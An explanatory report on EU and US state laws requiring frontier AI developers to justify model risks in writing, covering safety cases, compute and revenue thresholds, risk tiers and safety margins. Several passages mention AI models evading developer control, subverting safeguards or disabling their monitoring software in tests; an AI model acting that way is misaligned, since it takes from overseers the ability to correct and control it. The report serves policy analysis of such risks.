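# Legal requirements for frontier AI developers to justify the risks of their models in writing

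## Safety cases and the laws that ask developers to put risk reasoning in writing

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks with little help. Governments worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that it could escape its developer's control. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted or brought into force rules that require these companies to explain in writing how they assess and limit such risks. Most of the required documents are either frameworks, which cover a developer's methods across all its models, or separate reports, which accompany each new model.

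Engineers in older hazardous industries call the strongest form of written risk reasoning a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The AI laws differ on whether a developer must make such an argument or may simply describe its practices.

### What a safety case is

The safety case developed in British industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965, and defence, aerospace and the railways later adopted it. The standard definition comes from UK Ministry of Defence guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular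 application in a particular environment.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains the qualifications in that definition. Kelly prefers "acceptably safe" because nobody can reach absolute safety, and insists on a context because nobody can argue for safety without one. Kelly's example is a house brick, which is safe enough in a wall but less safe when thrown.

Kelly also works through the control system of an industrial press, a machine that could crush an operator's hand if it closed at the wrong moment. The top claim is that the control logic is free of faults. No single test could establish that, so the argument splits it into two claims, that the logic meets every safety requirement and that it avoids every software hazard the engineers identified. Each of these is split into narrower claims until evidence can support them directly. One narrower claim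 is that the press can close unintentionally past its point of no return only if a component fails. The evidence for it is a fault tree (a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it) and the results of tests for that hazard.

Engineers most often leave out the middle layer, the argument. Kelly reviewed a number of real safety cases and found hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables with little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. In Kelly's view, a document titled "Safety Case" is not a safety case if it contains no compelling argument. An AI developer's report also needs such an argument to count as a safety case, however many test scores it contains.

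The Ministry of Defence expects work on a safety case to begin when a project is still a concept and to continue as the design changes. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for adopting the term without this requirement. In their reading, the AI literature treats a model as safe to deploy because the developer tested the finished product and found nothing alarming. Trust in aircraft engines, by contrast, comes from engineering decisions at every stage of development, with testing as one step among many. A safety case assembled at the end risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues are criticising research papers rather than legal filings, but their warning also applies to the laws discussed here, which require much of their paperwork at release.

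It is also hard to define "a particular application in a particular environment" for a general-purpose model. Unlike the press, which does one job in one factory, the model does thousands of jobs for millions of people, many of whom its developer will never hear from.

### Describing, disclosing and justifying

A law can require a company to describe a process, disclose results, or justify a conclusion. These requirements are easy to confuse because one document can meet all three.

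Suppose a government regulated the press manufacturer. A duty to describe would require the manufacturer to set out its process, for example that it tests every control system before delivery and that a safety committee reviews the tests. A duty to disclose would require it to publish its results, such as two unintended closures in ten thousand cycles. A duty to justify would require it to explain why two in ten thousand is good enough, perhaps because a guard keeps hands out of the machine. A manufacturer can meet the first duty by honestly describing a poor process and the second by publishing alarming results. The duty to justify is harder for such a manufacturer to meet, because it must claim that the press is safe enough and give reasons that an outsider can attack.

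California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on description and disclosure. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. For each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Staff of the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), told legislators that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. This slightly understates the statute, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. But none of these duties requires the developer to conclude that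 a model is safe enough and defend that conclusion.

The European Commission's voluntary code of practice goes further. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that accept it to give the regulator a "detailed justification" of why a model's large-scale risks are acceptable, and to set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Five questions show how close a given document comes to a safety case:

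1. Must the developer claim that the risk is acceptable? Without a claim, a reader has nothing definite to dispute.
2. Must the developer give reasons? Reasons let an outsider look for the weak step, whereas a bare verdict leaves the outsider only the choice of trusting it or not.
3. Must the developer attach evidence? If the evidence stays inside the company, the argument rests on the company's word.
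4. Must the developer state what would undo the claim? Models gain tools, users and abilities after release, and a claim with no stated breaking point can easily outlive the facts behind it.
5. Must the developer face someone who can reject the claim? A company that earns money from a release is a poor sole judge of whether the release is safe.

The claim, reasons and evidence come from the definition of a safety case. The question about what would undo the claim reflects the engineering habit of revising a case as the system changes. The possibility of rejection comes from safety cases that an outside authority must approve. In British defence projects, according to ASEMS, the file includes the authority's approvals or rejections alongside the evidence.

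### From company policies to law

Companies wrote the first frameworks before any of these laws required them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

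A typical policy sets a threshold by naming an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as significantly helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company promises to test for that ability, and to add safeguards and tighten security when a model has it or comes close. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Nine policies, though not exactly the same nine, set conditions under which the company would withhold a release. Companies wrote these commitments themselves and could change them.

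European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, places four duties on the developers of the most capable models ("providers" in the Act). They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article gives no method for assessing a risk and no test for when a risk is acceptable. Developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. A developer that follows neither must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance.

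Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security ("the Code" below). They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other experts, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. Developers that agree to follow the Code, called signatories, send their documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code went far beyond what companies were then doing. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers may use a code to demonstrate compliance, but the "presumption of conformity" is attached to formal European standards. CSET's statement that signatories would enjoy that presumption therefore goes further than the Act.

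The EU's explicit duty to justify a model's risk is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate risks, which is much less specific, so a company that doesn't sign the Code has more room to dispute how much written justification it must provide.

In the United States, California moved first with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, and annual audits by outsiders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach, which pursues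 safety through transparency, "very light-touch". Even so, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed. Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

In the findings that open SB 53, California lawmakers credited the major developers with having already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but wrote that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In effect, the law made the companies' own invention compulsory for the largest developers, while leaving most of the content to those developers.

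New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier text and borrows much of California's wording, including the finding about voluntary frameworks. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, but New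 York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, words that California's statute lacks. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which Morrison Foerster covered that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Regime | Document covering all models | Document on a particular model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Safety and Security Framework | Safety and Security Model Report |
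| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework | Transparency report |

California and New York also require large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their own models.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

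The EU and the US states target different harms. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses and users that depend on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve.

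To make this workable, the European Commission lists four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a malicious actor to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
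- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those on the list. The Code's examples of areas to consider include threats to democratic processes, privacy and economic security.

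The American term, catastrophic risk, comes with numbers. In California and New York it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

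- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the size of harm and the kind of conduct it specifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. The statutes also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, from software combinations in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. The last exclusion means that a developer assessing weapons risk has to consider what its model adds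 to what a determined person could already find in a library or with a search engine.

The two terms overlap on weapons and loss of control but differ elsewhere. A campaign of AI-written propaganda that swung an election would count as harmful manipulation under the Code, but the American definition of catastrophic risk has no matching category. The Code also covers a model that helps criminals attack a hospital network. On the plain wording of the state laws, the same attack would not count if people directed it throughout, even if it killed 60 patients. Because the state laws' threshold applies to each incident separately, a wave of automated fraud that took $10 million from each of 200 companies, in 200 separate incidents, would not reach it despite costing $2 billion in total.

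The state laws set a minimum size for the disaster but no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance would count as "foreseeable and material." The European definition gives no figure for either size or likelihood.

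## Which developers and models are covered, and from when

Only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under these rules. The EU and the states identify those models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The states also use revenue to decide which developers must produce the more detailed documents.

### The compute thresholds

Lawmakers count computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

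That would put the model just over the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends.

A developer whose model is presumed to pose systemic risk may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less computation than the presumption requires, based on factors such as its capabilities and its number of business users in the EU. The binding Act thus provides for a reasoned written argument about a model's risk here, but from a developer that wants its model excluded from the regime.

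California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher, and call a model above it a "frontier model". Developers cannot seek an exemption for a model above the threshold, and officials cannot extend the laws to a model below it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore falls outside all three laws, regardless of its test results.

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend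 a new threshold to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

The rules for counting computation differ too. The states add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals also mention computation used to generate synthetic training data. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation, and may stay below both thresholds.

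Companies that adapt someone else's model are usually not covered either. Under California's and New York's definitions, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

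New York's law has its own exclusions. According to the New York State Senate, it covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium.

### The $500 million revenue line

All three states put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois sets this threshold in the General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. It excludes the revenue of minority investors without control. A laboratory that sells nothing therefore still counts as large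 if a big technology company owns it.

Developers below the threshold do not need a framework. They must still publish a short transparency report about each new frontier model, but they can leave out the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Revenue is a poor way to identify those companies, because it doesn't include investment. A start-up could raise $2 billion, spend most of it on training one of the most capable models in the world, and remain "small" because it had sold little. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million to $2 billion during 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. Under SB 53, the Department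 of Technology must keep the category aimed at "well-resourced" developers, which could be grounds for a test that counts capital as well as sales.

The AI Act has no comparable revenue threshold, so a developer with a single product and no profits has the same basic duties for a systemic-risk model as Google.

### The Code's legal status and its signatories

A developer can meet those European duties without signing the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways.

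A signature signals only an "intent to adhere" to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code but not complied with the Act.

A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the developer's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. So the Commission is likely to judge developers against the Code even if they rejected it.

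As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code of practice, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This puts it in the same position as a full signatory for the documents discussed here, but it has to satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

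Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign the EU Commission's AI code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. It was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, as were the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies owe safety documents, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no such models, and signing the chapter requires nothing of those firms unless they later train a much larger model.

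### When the duties begin

Every regime has a start date, and some duties begin later than the law that contains them.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties apply to developers of new general-purpose models |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the EU rules for new models |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect; large developers must register in both states |
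| August 2, 2027 | EU enforcement extends to models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers owe Illinois a framework and annual independent audits |

In the EU, developers had duties for a year before the AI Office could penalise them. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, described this staggered enforcement when the Code appeared. California gave developers much less time to prepare, about three months. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

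The EU's rules cover older models after a delay. US state laws require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, so a model that was already on the market when a state's law took effect may never need a report.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so they appear to fall due once the law takes effect in 2027. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This mismatch will rarely matter, because a developer of that size will normally already have a framework under California's law.

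### Registration in New York

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme through a new office, DIGIT, which opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

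The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- a point of contact for government inquiries, with two alternates.

The rule on naming owners is much stricter for private companies. A private developer, or one with a private parent, must name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or has held that much at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such holder.

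Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT divides its running costs among the registered companies, can fine a company that fails to file, and must publish a list of those that have filed.

The registration information listed in the statute does not include a model's abilities or the developer's safeguards, although DIGIT may ask for more. Registration is still useful because regulators and the public cannot easily tell from outside how much computation a company has used. The published list will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from the same date, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

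### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose three companies each release a new model worldwide in February 2027. A US laboratory with revenue of $20 billion trained its model using 3 × 10^26 operations. A start-up with revenue of $40 million and a lot of investors' money used 1.2 × 10^26. A Chinese company with revenue of $3 billion used 6 × 10^25, and it publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Only the laboratory and the start-up have signed the Code.

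| Developer | European Union | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Notification, framework, Model Report | Framework, full transparency report, summaries on internal use; registration in New York | Full transparency report, summaries on internal use, registration; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Start-up | Notification, framework, Model Report | Short transparency report | Short transparency report |
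| Chinese open-weight developer | Notification, proof of compliance by other means | Nothing | Nothing |

In Europe, the start-up must justify the risks of its model to the AI Office, just as the laboratory must. But no US state requires it to write down whether the model could help someone build a weapon. In the United States, it can instead publish a page that lists its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

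The Chinese company has no duties under the American state laws, because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its revenue doesn't matter, since the revenue test applies only to companies whose models exceed that threshold. The model is, however, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model there.

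Now suppose that its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights clearly counts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three statutes as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include effectively every major frontier developer in the world. On that interpretation, the Chinese company would have to produce the same state documents as the American laboratory and register in New York and Illinois.

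If it ignored them, the states could not simply hold responsible the American businesses that download the model and sell access to it. The duties to publish and register fall on whoever trained the model, and a business that only runs the model is not a frontier developer.

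## Deciding what risk is acceptable under the EU Code

A signatory may release a model only after deciding that its systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory writes the rules for that decision in its own framework and must justify them to the AI Office. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets no limit of its own on how likely or severe a disaster may be.

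### The framework and the four steps

Much of the framework describes how a signatory assesses and limits risk, which safeguards it would need as its models become more capable, whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, and how it will update the document. The signatory must also justify three parts: the points during development at which it runs extra tests, its acceptance criteria, and its forecasts of when its models will reach the next level of risk.

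The framework must also describe who is responsible for systemic risk. The Code separates four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how well they are managed, and assuring the board that their management is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division because it most needs clarifying among the Code's rules on responsibility. In the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient for a large company, the executives who manage the risks also run research or product development, and an executive with no such role monitors them.

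Before a model reaches the EU market, the developer must go through four steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks, including the four that every signatory must assess, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out the paths to harm, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
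3. It applies its acceptance criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, includes a detailed attack scenario. An AI system maps a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses in the control equipment and attacks several substations at once, leaving major cities without power for more than a week. A developer can then test whether its model is able to carry out each stage.

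During training, the Code requires only lighter tests, at trigger points the developer chooses. METR suggests running these tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles and before the model gets new tools, among other points.

The duty not to proceed covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. It also applies if the risk is acceptable now but will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. The developer must then withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the duty depends on the developer's own verdict, so a company that wrongly concludes that its model is acceptable has no reason under this rule to stop. An outsider who disagrees has to challenge the reasoning behind the verdict, which makes the standard for that reasoning important.

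### What a risk tier must be

For the four specified risks, the acceptance criteria must include risk tiers, which are levels of capability that stand for levels of risk. The developer must define the tiers in terms of what the model can do, although it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

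METR's cyber-offence tier meets the first two conditions. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, which a developer can test directly. A tier defined as "the model poses a serious cyber threat" would not suffice, because two honest testers could disagree about whether a model met it.

Developers must plan ahead to meet the condition about an unreached tier. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's template bases a tier on three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. As a precaution, their developers treated them as possibly able to help non-experts cause mass casualties. A company whose models have already reached that tier needs a second one above it. METR suggests setting it at the point where a model could raise experts to the level of a leading state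 weapons programme.

A model that reaches a tier can still pose an acceptable risk. In METR's template, a company can sell a model that reaches the cyber tier if it checks the identity of customers who want advanced cyber abilities, monitors for misuse, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The Code requires the capability that defines a tier to be measurable, but it doesn't require developers to measure how much risk they will accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it summarises the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

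Some risks do not fit well into tiers. METR offers no tier for harmful manipulation and leaves a blank for companies to fill in, although the Code does not exempt this risk. Loss of control depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Two models may be equally good at disabling their monitoring software, but only one does it in tests. A tier based on ability alone would treat them the same. The Code permits developers to include tendencies in their tiers but does not require it.

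For risks other than the four the Code specifies, such as threats to privacy, a developer may use other criteria where capability-based tiers are unsuitable. This partly answers Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), whose paper *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. They point out that biased decisions in hiring or lending can spread across an economy through quite ordinary models, and that research on financial crises looks for systemic risk in the connections between institutions. Although the Code can let a developer measure discrimination by something other than capability, it cannot widen the Act's definition, which counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

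### Justifying the tiers and forecasting the next one

A signatory must justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Listing the tiers and safeguards is not enough. If a company plans to add filters once a model reaches its cyber tier, it must explain why filters are enough at that tier and why a model just below it doesn't need them. The signatory justifies this general rule in its framework, and later justifies its decision on a particular model in the Model Report.

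Developers need to justify the overall risk separately, because risks that are tolerable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance per year of a disaster from each of four independent risks. The chance of at least one disaster is then almost 4% per year, which the developer might not have accepted if it had considered the total.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that company frameworks often omit this adding-up of risks or only imply it. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. The paper leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the Code it does, because each identified risk must be acceptable, as well as the total. A developer therefore cannot offset an unacceptable biological risk with an unusually low risk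 in cyber offence. Some other industries allow this kind of trade-off. The Code lets the developer decide how to calculate the total.

For each risk with tiers, the developer must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. In METR's template, the developer gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having such a model.

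The forecast covers models that a developer will "have", including those it never releases. Making a forecast makes it harder for the developer to claim surprise later. If it has told the AI Office that it will probably reach its next cyber risk tier by the spring, it should have the matching safeguards ready by then. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong date is presumably not a breach in itself.

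### The safety margin

A test score is an imperfect guide to what a model will do in the world, so the developer must leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty.

The source of a risk may change after the assessment, such as when a model gains new tools that make it more capable. The assessment may also be wrong. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, which is called under-elicitation, and the Code tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Finally, the safeguards may fail because users find ways around them or the model itself subverts them.

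The Code requires the safety margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size. This is still more than many companies had been doing. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often apply their thresholds without safety margins.

### A hypothetical cyber-offence decision

Suppose a developer adopts METR's cyber tier, a 50% success rate on eight-hour challenges. Under the developer's framework, a model below the tier can go on general release. If a model is at or above the tier, the developer must first add identity checks, monitoring and filters. The figures that follow are invented.

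The new model solves 76 of 200 challenges, or 38%, which appears well below the threshold. According to the developer's records, outside testers using better tools scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than its own staff with its last three models. Updates and new tools added another 4 to 7 points in the six months after each release. The developer uses the top of both ranges.

| Step | Success rate |
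|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | +8 points |
| Allowance for later improvement | +7 points |
| Score used for the decision | 53% |
| Tier | 50% |

The developer must treat the model as having reached the tier, so it cannot go ahead with the planned general release. It adds the safeguards and assesses the model again, and the third kind of uncertainty now matters. The filters stop 97% of harmful requests in ordinary tests but only 85% when skilled testers try to get round them. The developer should therefore assume that the filters stop at most 85%. It also has to argue that the remaining 15% would not enable a large-scale attack, perhaps because its monitoring catches users who keep trying. If that argument holds, it can release the model with the safeguards. Otherwise it has to restrict access further or hold the model back.

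A less cautious developer with the same model and the same records might use the bottom of both ranges. Its adjusted score would be 45%, and it would release the model to everyone without the extra safeguards. The AI Office could reasonably object that this margin is too small. With only 200 challenges, sampling error alone is about seven points either way at the 95% confidence level, so the true score could be above the threshold. But the Code contains no number that would settle the dispute.

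### Developers set their own criteria

A company has the same freedom in setting the tier itself. If it dislikes the result at 50%, it could have set the tier at 60%, provided it could justify that choice.

Developers decide how much risk to accept, but they must define their criteria beforehand, which CSET saw as a safeguard against adjusting their tolerance when a release is at stake. The Code only partly prevents such adjustments. A developer must have approved its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but it can update the framework later, even shortly before the next release, because the Code sets no minimum gap between the two. It must record and explain the change.

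The thresholds in companies' published policies can differ widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three developers. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause, so the same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic must still include a cyber tier in its framework for the AI Office, but the Code does not bring the developers' thresholds into line with each other.

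In older industries, by contrast, regulators set limits on risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI capability tier is a proxy for risk that leaves out much of what determines the harm, including how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that no major framework for regulating AI has yet specified acceptable risk in measurable terms.

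The Code also allows purely qualitative estimates. A developer must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it may express the result as a score such as "moderate", or as a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact". One reader may take "unlikely" to mean one in five, while another may take it to mean one in 10,000. A developer could decide to accept any risk that it rates as moderate and then rate its model's risk as moderate, and nobody could show from the words alone that the rating was wrong.

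There is a respectable case for tolerating this, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics comparable to aviation regulators' records of an enormous number of flights. Anterola and colleagues tried to put thresholds on a common scale by calculating expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. If 10,000 attacks a year succeed 2% of the time and cost €1 million each, the expected harm is €200 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to €360 million. The model accounts for the extra €160 million, and a regulator could set a limit on that increase.

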